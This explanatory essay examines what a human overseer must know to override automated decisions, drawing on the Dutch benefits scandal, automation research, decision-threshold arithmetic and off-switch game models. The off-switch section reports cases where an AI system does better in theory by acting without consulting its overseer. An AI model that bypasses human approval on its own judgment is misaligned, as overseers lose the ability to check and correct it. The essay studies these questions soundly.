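# What a Human Overseer Must Know to Override an Automated Decision

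## Human override of automated decisions: the basic arrangement

Many organisations let software make decisions that clerks, doctors, pilots and plant operators used to make, and assign a person to oversee it. This overseer may override the system's decisions, which means stopping, changing or reversing them. Employers and legislators treat the arrangement as a safeguard in which the system does the routine work and the overseer catches its mistakes, but it works only if the overseer can tell a mistake from a correct decision.

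The Dutch tax authorities adopted a system of this kind for childcare benefits in 2013. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it, a risk classification model scored each application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. The more an application resembled earlier ones recorded as inaccurate, the higher its score. Applications with low scores went through automatically. Those with the highest scores went to a civil servant for manual review, who could label an application fraudulent or decline to, but was not told why its score was high.

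A high score might have reflected a real discrepancy in the file, which would call for a closer look at the paperwork. Or much of the score might have come from the applicant's lack of Dutch citizenship, which the model used as a yes/no parameter, and the official would then need to set the score aside. (The Dutch government denied that this made nationality a risk factor; Amnesty International rejects the distinction.) An official who sees only the number cannot tell which of these to do. Officials presumably had the application during the manual review, but nothing showed them which parts of it had produced the score.

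Tens of thousands of parents and caregivers faced false accusations of fraud, and the Dutch Cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The missing explanation was one of several causes, and a better-informed official would not have fixed all of them. Amnesty also blames harsh recovery rules, officials who ignored warnings, and pressure on the tax authorities to seize enough money to cover the cost of looking for fraud.

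### Where the person stands

An automated decision is an output that a system produces by fixed rules or a learned model, and that either takes effect directly or goes to a person as the proposed outcome. Amnesty's glossary uses "automated" only for systems with no human involved and calls the rest "semi-automated". Under European data protection law, by contrast, a decision rests "solely" on automated processing when there is no meaningful human intervention, according to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the General Data Protection Regulation. On that reading, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person merely signs what the system proposes.

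*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, is the record of a 2025 research seminar. It summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed the points at which a person can intervene in an automated decision. Three of these matter most for override: approval before the system acts, monitoring with a veto while it acts, and review afterwards. They differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing.

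Under approval, often called having a human "in the loop", the system proposes an action, which happens only if a person agrees. The drawback is that the overseer has to judge every case, including the many that are fine, as fast as cases arrive.

A human "on the loop" watches the system act on its own and can veto its actions. An action goes ahead unless the overseer intervenes, so the overseer must first notice that there is a decision to make. One working group at the seminar considered a remote overseer responsible for a fleet of driverless vehicles. The overseer does not watch continuously. Vehicles escalate critical situations but handle decisions that cannot wait. Since the overseer comes to each situation from some other task, the group wanted the interface to show the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action before the takeover. This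 design still relies on the vehicle to detect that it needs help, so a vehicle whose software misreads the road without registering the error will not request it.

Review happens after the system has acted, often because the person affected has contested the decision. The reviewer usually has more time, and the complainant may bring evidence the system never had. But the harm may already be done, and people can contest only what they can find out about. Dutch parents who asked which of their information was wrong often got no answer.

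Real arrangements mix these positions. An application was labelled fraudulent only after the Dutch civil servant agreed, so the official's role there was approval. But according to Amnesty's summary, the authorities also suspended the benefits of people the model selected, and in that suspension the official looks more like a reviewer who comes in afterwards.

### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to override a decision, while effective authority also requires the information, time and skill to use that right well. Economists draw a closely related distinction between formal and "real" authority. The civil servant had formal authority but very little effective authority. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, operators should have both. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human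 Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) summarises the guidance as requiring that operators have the authority to act independently without fear of repercussions and access to the information they need to understand and evaluate the system's decisions.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the fullest account of what turns the right into an ability. They begin with the purpose. Oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so the thing to ask is what has to be true of a person for that person to reduce it. Their answer has four parts:

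- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or to its effects. A broken stop button fails this test, and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call such things "pseudo-options".
- Epistemic access: the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- Self-control: the overseer can settle on any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
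- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to the other interests at stake, and is not serving a prejudice or a conflicting target.

An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. Each condition is a matter of degree, and "effective" here means effective enough for the setting. The Dutch official had causal power but lacked epistemic access. The official's employer also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which made fitting intentions less likely.

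According to Sterz and colleagues, epistemic access requires the overseer to understand what the system is doing and what state it is in, the risks and benefits involved, the available ways to intervene, what each intervention would bring about, and which of those results is best. Some cases also require knowledge of social or cultural norms, without which the overseer could see a harm and fail to recognise it. An overseer may be unsure or ignorant of some of this and still know enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight.

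How much an overseer must know depends heavily on what happens when they stop the system. In an example that Sterz and colleagues use for another purpose, someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button. This person needs to see where the robot's arm is going and know that the button stops it, but need not know why it is moving that way. That is enough because stopping the robot is safe and causes little disruption. An aircraft in flight cannot be safely stopped like this, nor is there really a safe default for a benefits claim, since a wrongful refusal can ruin a family and approving every claim means no longer checking them. Where no harmless default exists, the overseer must know both that something is wrong and what to do instead.

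The definition depends largely on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say that they kept it vague on purpose because settings differ, and that they do not try to settle how much effectiveness is enough. That is reasonable for a general definition, but it gives limited help to an employer who has to decide what goes on an overseer's screen. The regulator's advice has the same gap. In its checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter approaches where it is low.

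The same four conditions can be used to check what a legal text covers and omits. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the version the European Parliament approved in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable an overseer to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt the system in a safe state. Sterz and colleagues sort the powers to reverse and to halt under causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding under epistemic access. They also note that the list doesn't mention the system's input. This omission matters because an overseer can interpret a score correctly without knowing that it came from a wrong address or somebody else's file.

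Sterz and colleagues add that common accounts of moral responsibility require the same three conditions: causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So an overseer who could not have known that a decision was wrong was not morally responsible for letting it pass, even if the job description assigns them responsibility. They warn against reading this as a legal rule. An organisation that appoints an uninformed overseer has someone to blame who is not morally responsible.

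A more recent definition builds on these conditions and judges oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using that system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. The work may be shared, for example among an operator who watches single outputs, an expert who takes the borderline cases, and developers who follow the system's behaviour over weeks.

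Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly ambitious roles for a human overseer. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. Synergy is the hardest because an override can itself be a mistake, and an overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad will accept some wrong ones and override some right ones. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

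### Why watching a system is hard

Some of what an overseer needs to know stays the same from day to day, such as how the system works and what the stop button does. The rest changes by the minute, and researchers call knowledge of it situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who formally defined the term in 1988, divides it into three levels: perception of the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension of what they mean together for one's goals, and projection of what will happen next. For example, an overseer of driverless vehicles might see that a vehicle has stopped, understand that a delivery van is blocking its lane, and foresee that the queue behind it will reach a level crossing within a minute. Perception alone does not give the overseer a reason to act, even with all the data on the screen.

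Critics have called the concept of situation awareness circular. An investigator infers from an operator's bad response that the operator had lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the response. The objection is much weaker when the investigator has separate evidence of what the operator saw and believed before acting. Accident reports that provide such evidence deserve more weight than those that only apply the label.

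Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. A good record encourages this because, as Sterz and colleagues note, it is rational to turn to other work when a system is nearly always right. After a long run without bad consequences, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The output can also affect how a person interprets the evidence. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant becomes more alert to facts that fit the score. One remedy Sterz and colleagues discuss is to withhold the output until the overseer has formed a view of the case.

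The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch a system do work they used to do. It can occur without automation bias, because an operator may distrust a plant's control system and still not know the plant's state when an alarm sounds.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that such difficulties come with the job that designers leave to people. Her subject was industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the automatic control and taking over when something abnormal happens. Removing the easy parts of the work also makes the hard parts harder.

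To take over a process, an operator needs to know what it is doing, and that knowledge takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process, so that they had predictions and decisions ready for use. Someone monitoring an automated process who has to act quickly in an emergency has had no such time and acts on minimal information. The automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control. Telling people to pay closer attention does not help. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.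 Having operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the operator must check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions. If the computer considers more dimensions than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and the company has already decided that the operator's judgment is worse than the computer's. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She suggests that where people must follow the details, the computer should use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

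Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument based on earlier studies, and it does not measure how often the problems it describes occur. A follow-up some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed published cases and found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained, though it could not determine how widespread they were. The argument also has an important limit when applied to override. The task is impossible for an overseer who has the same information as the computer and less ability to process it, but it may be feasible for one with independent information, meaning evidence about the case that comes neither from the system nor from the data the system used. For example, a benefits official who telephones the nursery and learns that the child attends four days a week can tell that the risk model has flagged an honest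 claim, even though the official cannot process data as well as the model.

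## What an override is worth with and without information

Phoning the nursery takes an official's time. Whether the call is worthwhile depends on how often the risk model is wrong, how much harm a mistake does in each direction, and how well the nursery's answer separates wrong decisions from right ones. A short calculation combines these factors and applies to overrides in general.

### The threshold for overriding

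Suppose an automated decision is wrong with probability p. Letting a wrong decision stand costs L, and overriding a right one costs C. Overriding a wrong decision puts it right, and leaving a right one alone costs nothing. Now suppose the overseer, given everything they know about the case, puts the probability of error at q. An override saves L with probability q and wastes C with probability 1 − q, so it pays on average when q·L is greater than (1 − q)·C. Rearranged, the rule is to override only if

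q > C / (L + C)

Suppose a system gets 2 decisions in 100 wrong, with L = 10 and C = 1 in whatever unit the organisation uses. The threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, so an override can be justified even when the decision is probably right. An overseer who knows nothing about the particular case has only the base rate of 0.02, which is far below the threshold. This overseer should therefore never override, and the right to do so adds nothing. Overriding everything would save an average of 0.2 per decision by catching every error, but would lose an average of 0.98 per decision by overturning those that were right.

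Suppose next that the overseer examines each case and flags some decisions as wrong, with hit rate s and false-alarm rate f. Overriding on every flag gains, per decision,

p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·C

The first part is what the overseer saves on wrong decisions, and the second is what they waste on right ones.

| What the overseer can tell | s | f | Probability of error after a flag | Gain from overriding on every flag | Gain if the overseer acts rationally |
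|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flags everything) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.78 | 0 |
| A little | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.036 | 0 |
| Much more | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second row, 20 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong. The overseer flags 16 of them, but also flags 196 of the 980 right ones. Only 7.5 per cent of the 212 flagged decisions are therefore wrong, which is still below the threshold, so an overseer who understands this will ignore their own flags. In the third row, false alarms fall to 49, about one in four flagged decisions is wrong, and the overseer gains more than half of the 0.2 that perfect knowledge would bring.

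The two middle rows have the same hit rate. What matters is the ratio of hits to false alarms, and a flag is useless until that ratio passes a fixed value:

s / f > (C / L) · (1 − p) / p

In the example, the right-hand side is 4.9. The overseer with a little information has a ratio of 4, and the better-informed one has a ratio of 16.

We therefore learn little about an overseer from a high hit rate alone. If false alarms did no harm, an overseer could reject everything and catch every error (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in five language models. The models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which violated one of the customer's stated criteria, and could always see the review that exposed the violation. They caught between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the errors. But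 the worst model also rejected 58 per cent of the correct recommendations, and 96 per cent when the recommendation came with a detailed account of how it had supposedly been checked. (The account barely affected the two most advanced models.) Even at 58 per cent, the worst model's ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate is about 1.7. With the costs and base rate used here, overriding on its flags would do more harm than having no overseer. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers, though their rates would have to be measured separately.

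The required ratio rises as systems improve. If the system is wrong only twice in 1,000 decisions, the ratio must exceed 49.9, and the overseer with s = 0.8 and f = 0.05 no longer improves the outcome. A more accurate system therefore needs a more discerning overseer, unless the remaining errors are much more harmful.

High stakes instead favor overriding. With L = 1,000 and p still at 0.02, the threshold drops to about 0.001, so an overseer who knows nothing about the case should stop everything. The same is true when most of what the system proposes is wrong, as it would be for a Patriot missile battery whose targets are nearly all friendly aircraft. The overseer then needs information that shows when to let the system go ahead, because without it there is little reason to run the system.

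An organisation can also change the base rate of errors among the cases that reach the overseer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a system that settles cases with high or low confidence scores itself and sends only those in between to a person. If 5 per cent of the cases sent for review are wrong instead of 2 per cent, the required ratio falls to 1.9. The overseer with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, who was useless before, now gains 0.21 on each reviewed case. However, because the system's own confidence determines which cases are reviewed, errors that it makes with high confidence never reach a person.

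The simple formula leaves out the time a review takes and the possibility that an override may replace one wrong decision with another. Even a perfect overseer gains only 0.2 per decision in the example, so a review is not worth doing if the time it takes is worth more than that. If the overseer's replacement decision recovers only half of L on average, the threshold rises from 0.091 to 0.167, so an overseer who doesn't know what to do instead needs stronger evidence that something is wrong. It is also hard to estimate s and f for real overseers, because in ordinary work nobody knows how many of the unflagged decisions were wrong.

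### Why a little information may be worth nothing

The stretch in which information has no value is an example of a general result that Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. Chade and Schlee restate it in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2001). If the amount of information is measured by a number that starts at zero, where signals carry no information, then under fairly mild conditions the first small amount has no value. Information that is worth something in larger amounts must therefore have increasing returns over some range. Chade and Schlee list consequences that Radner and Stiglitz drew from this: people will not buy small quantities of information, demand for it jumps as the price falls, and people tend to specialise in producing it.

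Information is useful to an overseer only if it changes what they do. If the overseer's initial estimate of the probability of error is well below the threshold for overriding, weak evidence changes the estimate slightly but leaves it below the threshold, so the overseer still doesn't override.

A little information can help when one of these conditions fails. One condition is that the best action at the outset is clear. An overseer whose probability of error is already at the threshold is indifferent between overriding and not, and can gain from even slight evidence. Another condition is that beliefs change smoothly as information is added. Chade and Schlee give an example in which this fails because one signal occurs only in one state of the world, so receiving it settles the matter. Such evidence, even if rare, can be worth more than a weak indication on every case. A complaint with a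 birth certificate attached may be evidence of this kind. If such documents reach the overseer in only 1 per cent of wrong decisions, and never in right ones, they bring a gain of 0.002 per decision, and the gain grows in proportion to that share.

Flags are also cruder than most evidence. Suppose the overseer's own check gives a graded reading that tends to be higher for wrong decisions, and that the readings for right and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width. The overseer can choose to override only on very high readings, so there is some gain as soon as the curves separate, but most of it comes after the overseer is already fairly good at telling the cases apart. In the running example, the best policy gains about 0.00004 per decision when the centres are half a standard deviation apart, 0.01 at one standard deviation, 0.08 at two and 0.15 at three.

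Whitmeyer (2024) qualifies the general claim in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, showing that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on how information is measured. But under any measure, a simple flag with a ratio below 4.9 is useless, because it should not change what the overseer does.

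This affects how an organisation spends a fixed amount of checking time. If an overseer has an hour for thirty cases, spending two minutes on each may leave every probability below the threshold, while spending half an hour on each of two cases may produce two decisions worth acting on. Which is better depends on the work, but there is no reason to presume that an even split is.

There is some evidence that differences in information separate useful overrides from useless ones in practice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studies bail judges who had the same formal authority to override an algorithm's recommendation. When they used it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant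 private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. The paper calls its evidence on the judges' behaviour suggestive, so it doesn't establish that better information would have improved the other judges' overrides.

### Why an uninformed superior approves

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows that an overseer who lacks information can do best by approving nearly everything. In its model, a superior and a subordinate in a firm can carry out one project or none. Several candidate projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be very bad, so nobody wants to pick one at random without information.

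The superior's favourite project would bring her a profit of B. The subordinate's favourite brings him a private benefit of b. If the subordinate gets his way, the superior receives αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his choice suits her. If she gets her way, he receives βb on average. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost of effort g_P(E). The subordinate learns with probability e, at a cost g_A(e). When the superior has formal authority, their expected payoffs are

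u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

When the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite project. When she isn't and the subordinate is, she approves his proposal. It may not be the best project for her, but αB is more than the zero she gets from doing nothing, and choosing another project would be a gamble. The subordinate then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, although the superior could legally reverse him. He has it with probability (1 − E)·e, so his real authority grows as she knows less.

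Suppose B = 100, α = 0.6 and e = 0.8. A superior who never learns anything approves every proposal and expects a payoff of 48. One with the same formal authority who is informed half the time expects 74, before subtracting her own costs.

Each party chooses how hard to investigate, and the best choices satisfy

(1 − α·e)·B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)·b = g_A′(e)

where the right-hand sides are the costs of a little more effort. The superior investigates less when the subordinate's choices suit her well and when he is usually informed. So a good record reduces checking even if nobody becomes careless. The subordinate also investigates less when the superior is likely to overrule him, because he then has less chance of getting the benefit of what he learns.

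When the superior has m subordinates instead of one, her cost depends on her total effort across all of them, and her condition becomes (1 − α·e)·B = g_P′(m·E). Each extra subordinate raises the marginal cost of attention to the others, so E falls. If cost rises with the square of total effort and the subordinates' effort stays the same, a superior with ten subordinates is informed about each one a tenth as often as a superior with one. She works as hard as before but approves more proposals without knowing whether they are good. She also makes only a cursory check, and is more likely to approve, when waiting for more information would use up much of a project's useful life.

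Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should overload its superiors to some degree. Overloaded superiors can credibly promise not to interfere, which encourages subordinates to look for good projects. This benefit is hard to transfer to software, because a risk model doesn't search harder for good decisions when its overseer is too busy to overrule it. An employer who gives one person hundreds of automated decisions an hour to review therefore loses control without gaining the initiative that might justify that loss in a human hierarchy.

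In the model, a subordinate also has a reason to withhold information that may make the superior's investigation easier. He gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e, meaning that he expects to benefit more from an informed superior's choice than from the chance of getting his own way. When their interests differ enough, he tells her less because she has formal authority over him.

### When a system with private information should defer

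A system may have reason to act without consulting its overseer even when their interests don't conflict. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, begins with a human and a robot who share a payoff. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. The human knows what she wants, but the robot is unsure. Waiting is then best for the robot, because the human will stop the actions that would harm her and allow the rest. This argument assumes that she knows everything the robot knows.

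In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. The human and the AI system still share the same payoff, but each sees only part of the situation. In one example, the AI system has code that would delete some files for the human. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI system knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth the following.

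| What the human sees | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always waits for approval, the human refuses on version 1.0, where she faces an even chance of +3 and −5, and approves on version 2.0, where she faces an even chance of −1 and +5. The expected payoff is 1. The human and the system do better if the system runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code without her approval risks at most a harmless failure at −1. When the system does ask, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0, where the payoff would be −5, and approves on version 2.0, where it is +5. The expected payoff rises to 7/4. A perfectly rational human with the same aims as the system is therefore better off if it sometimes bypasses her.

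The best arrangement is for the system to report the type of code before she decides. She would then run legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0. The expected payoff would be 2, and the system could defer to her every time.

Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. There is an optimal policy in which the system always defers if the human knows everything relevant that the system knows, and one in which it never defers if the system knows everything relevant that the human knows. These results hold even if neither knows the whole situation. If the system can tell the human everything it has seen, the first condition is met and the system can always defer.

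Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the system defer less. In a variant of the file example, the human sees only whether her version begins with 1 or 2, and the system does best by always waiting. When she sees the full version number, the system does best by running one type of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because her added knowledge lets them divide the work in a way they couldn't before. Garber and colleagues also give a case in which a system that knows less defers less.

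Limited communication can have the same effect. In their example, the system may be in one of two rare situations with very high stakes or in a common one with modest stakes. The human has her own information about whether acting would be good.

- If the system can send no message, it does best by always deferring. The expected payoff is 7.5.
- If it can send one of two messages, it can defer only in the rare situations, use the messages to tell the human which one it is in, and act alone in the common one. The expected payoff is 9.75.
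- If it can send one of three messages, it can report exactly what it sees and always defer again, for an expected payoff of 10.25.

If the system deferred in all three situations with only two messages, one message would have to cover both a rare situation and the common one. The human could not tell them apart and would sometimes approve the wrong thing. If the system instead decides the common situation itself, it can use both messages for the rare situations, where her judgment matters most. Because those situations can be arbitrarily rare, adding one message can turn a system that always defers into one that hardly ever does.

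The paper's example needs a small correction. With the printed numbers, a system with two messages can also reach 9.75 by always deferring and using one message for two situations, so reduced deference is only tied for the best policy. Raising one unweighted payoff from 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie and gives the result that Garber and colleagues state.

They also consider a human who infers nothing from the system asking her. More information can then lower the expected payoff, because she and the system no longer coordinate. An overseer therefore has to know when the system does and doesn't ask for help, as well as the facts of the case.

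These results apply to an idealised game with one round, in which the human is rational, shares the system's goals, and can be consulted without penalty. They do not justify bypassing the overseer when the system's aims differ from hers. Garber and colleagues leave open whether their odd cases arise often in the real world. They also warn that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about, in which case a system that bypasses her to maximise it may do harm.

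*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which a system chooses between acting and asking. Its model includes a penalty for asking and connects this line of work to the override threshold. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, but the floor operator cannot see the problem. Picking the item is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. By the formula above, with C = 430 and L = 840, the operator should stop the robot when she thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430/1270, or about 0.34. She puts it at 0.30, so she would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot picks the item without asking and the stack collapses.

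The failure disappears if the robot asks for help only when it has detected a hazard and the operator knows this. A request then raises her probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 1, and she stops the robot. If the robot asked about everything, her probability would stay at 0.30. The value of a request therefore again depends on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, here how often the system asks for help when there is a hazard and how often it asks when there is none.

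### What authority can do without information

One could object that this view of authority is too narrow. A manager who rarely knows the details can still keep people honest, shut down an operation that has gone wrong, and answer for it afterwards. An overseer can use authority in these ways without judging every decision as it happens.

The most familiar benefit of an override is deterrence, which requires the overseer to learn something about what the person did. Aghion and Tirole contrast their own model with monitoring models, in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking after the fact makes people behave better. Suppose a person gains G by misbehaving and pays a penalty K whenever the overseer objects. The overseer objects to misconduct with probability s and to good conduct with probability f. Misconduct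 adds (s − f)·K to the expected penalty, and the person is deterred only if this is more than G. An overseer who knows nothing about the person's conduct objects equally often in both cases, so s equals f and no penalty is large enough to deter misconduct.

Deterrence requires less information, because the overseer can get it after the decision and for only a sample of cases. An overseer can even bluff for a while if people believe that checks take place. But the threat of a check works only on someone who responds to it, which may include the firm that built a fixed scoring rule but not the rule itself.

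An uninformed superior can also use authority to get information. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the subordinate's possible projects would cause the superior a loss. She can refuse to approve anything until he shows evidence that his proposal is not that project. Similarly, the overseer of an automated system could refuse to let a decision take effect until the file contains, for example, a supporting document. This is probably the best use of a veto by someone who knows little. The overseer must still know what could go wrong and be able to check the evidence, and the delay can do serious harm when it holds up good decisions.

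An overseer needs less detail to halt a whole system than to override a single decision. The overseer can look at overall results, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "over the loop". The same threshold applies, but to the system's current error rate instead of the probability of error in one case. In the running example, halting a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time loses 0.78 per decision. If the error rate has risen to 15 per cent, halting it gains 0.65 per decision. The overseer can therefore decide whether to halt without knowing which decisions are wrong, but must know that the error rate has changed. However, a halt comes too late for the people whose cases revealed the problem.

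Responsibility is harder to assess. Making a named person answer for errors may give that person, or their employer, a reason to get better information. Aghion and Tirole report that legal scholars have long favoured holding a superior liable when she can intervene directly and the subordinate cannot pay. They also report growing support for the view that liability should follow real authority, so that a director involved in fewer activities would bear more liability. On that view, the law should not treat an overloaded overseer as having been in control.

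Blame can also make overrides worse, because overseers weigh the consequences for themselves. Suppose an official faces a personal penalty of 5 for overriding a right decision but only 2 for approving a wrong one that the system recommended. The official's own threshold for overriding is 5/7, or 0.71, while the threshold for the organisation and the public is still 0.091. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright reads the results as consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. If so, the judges needed no new information about the defendant to change their decisions, and an employer who wants overseers to act on what they know has to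 consider what happens to them when they wrongly override the system.

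## What an overseer has to know, and how to work it out

To apply the override threshold, an overseer needs the probability that this decision is wrong, the cost of a mistake in each direction, and enough time to act. Six pieces of information supply these. An automated insulin pump, one of the cases that Gaube and colleagues work through, shows the need for each. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a sensor that estimates their glucose. Software predicts where the glucose is heading, and the pump adjusts the background dose of insulin by itself, often while the wearer sleeps. The wearer is the overseer, and can override a dose or switch the automation off. The wearer needs to know:

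- The state of the world, here the wearer's actual blood glucose, recent meals and exercise. A dose is right or wrong only in relation to these, and without them the wearer can check the pump only against its own readings. Shakiness and sweating are evidence of low glucose, and a fingerstick blood test is stronger evidence.
- What the system is doing, and in which mode. If a lost Bluetooth connection has stopped the automatic adjustment, a wearer who doesn't know this will wait for a correction that never comes.
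- What data the system used, where they came from and how old they are. Someone who sleeps on their sensor can compress it, which makes it read too low. The software then cuts the insulin, which is the correct response to the reading and the wrong one for the person.
- How often the system errs in cases of this kind. If errors cluster at night or after exercise, an average over all doses will make the pump look more reliable at those times than it is.
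- What each available intervention would cause. Extra insulin adds to whatever is still active from earlier doses, so a correction that fits the current reading can bring on a dangerous low later. Switching the pump off is not safe for long either, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.
- How long remains to act. A wearer whose glucose is drifting down has time for a fingerstick test. One whose glucose is falling fast may have to eat sugar first and test afterwards.

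The list adds the error rate, the data and the time left to Sterz and colleagues' account of epistemic access. Few overseers need all six items, and a designer can drop any item that could not affect what the overseer does.

Supplying an item doesn't guarantee that the overseer will know it. Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for successful monitoring: the information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. A glucose alarm that the wearer sleeps through meets only the first. The list deals with availability, while noticing and interpretation depend on displays, training and workload.

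### Deriving the list for a particular job

Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, also developed goal-directed task analysis to find out what a job requires at each level. An analyst interviews experienced people about their goals and divides each goal into subgoals. For each subgoal, the analyst writes the decisions it involves as questions and asks what a person would have to perceive, understand and foresee to answer them. Other experts then correct the result. The interviews are about what people would ideally know, because asking which screens they use now would copy the gaps in those screens into the new design.

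One decision for the Dutch benefits official would be whether an application is honest. The official has to perceive the hours on the nursery's invoice, understand whether they match the hours in the application, and foresee what will happen to the family if payments stop during the check. The risk score enters the analysis only when the analyst adds a second decision, whether to act on the score. That decision requires knowing what the score was made from and how often it is wrong. An analysis of the job as it was before automation would miss this second decision.

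One way to find out what overseers need to know is to let people try the oversight before asking them about it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the model was weak and look there for undeserved points, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They said it would help to have insight into the model's capabilities and decision process, and a clear statement of their own task. The workshops did not test whether providing these things would help them catch more errors.

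Experts can describe only the problems they have met or can imagine, and some of the worst failures are new. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design for such failures and set out its theory in a 1992 paper, *Ecological Interface Design*. The designer starts by describing the controlled process at five levels, which Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy: the purpose of the process, the laws and balances it obeys, its general functions such as heating or storing, the equipment, and the equipment's appearance and location. Each level gives the reason for the one below it and depends on that level to work. An operator can look up the hierarchy to see why a valve is open, or down it to see how to restore a balance. The display shows all the levels and the links between them, including the balances that a conventional display leaves the operator to work out.

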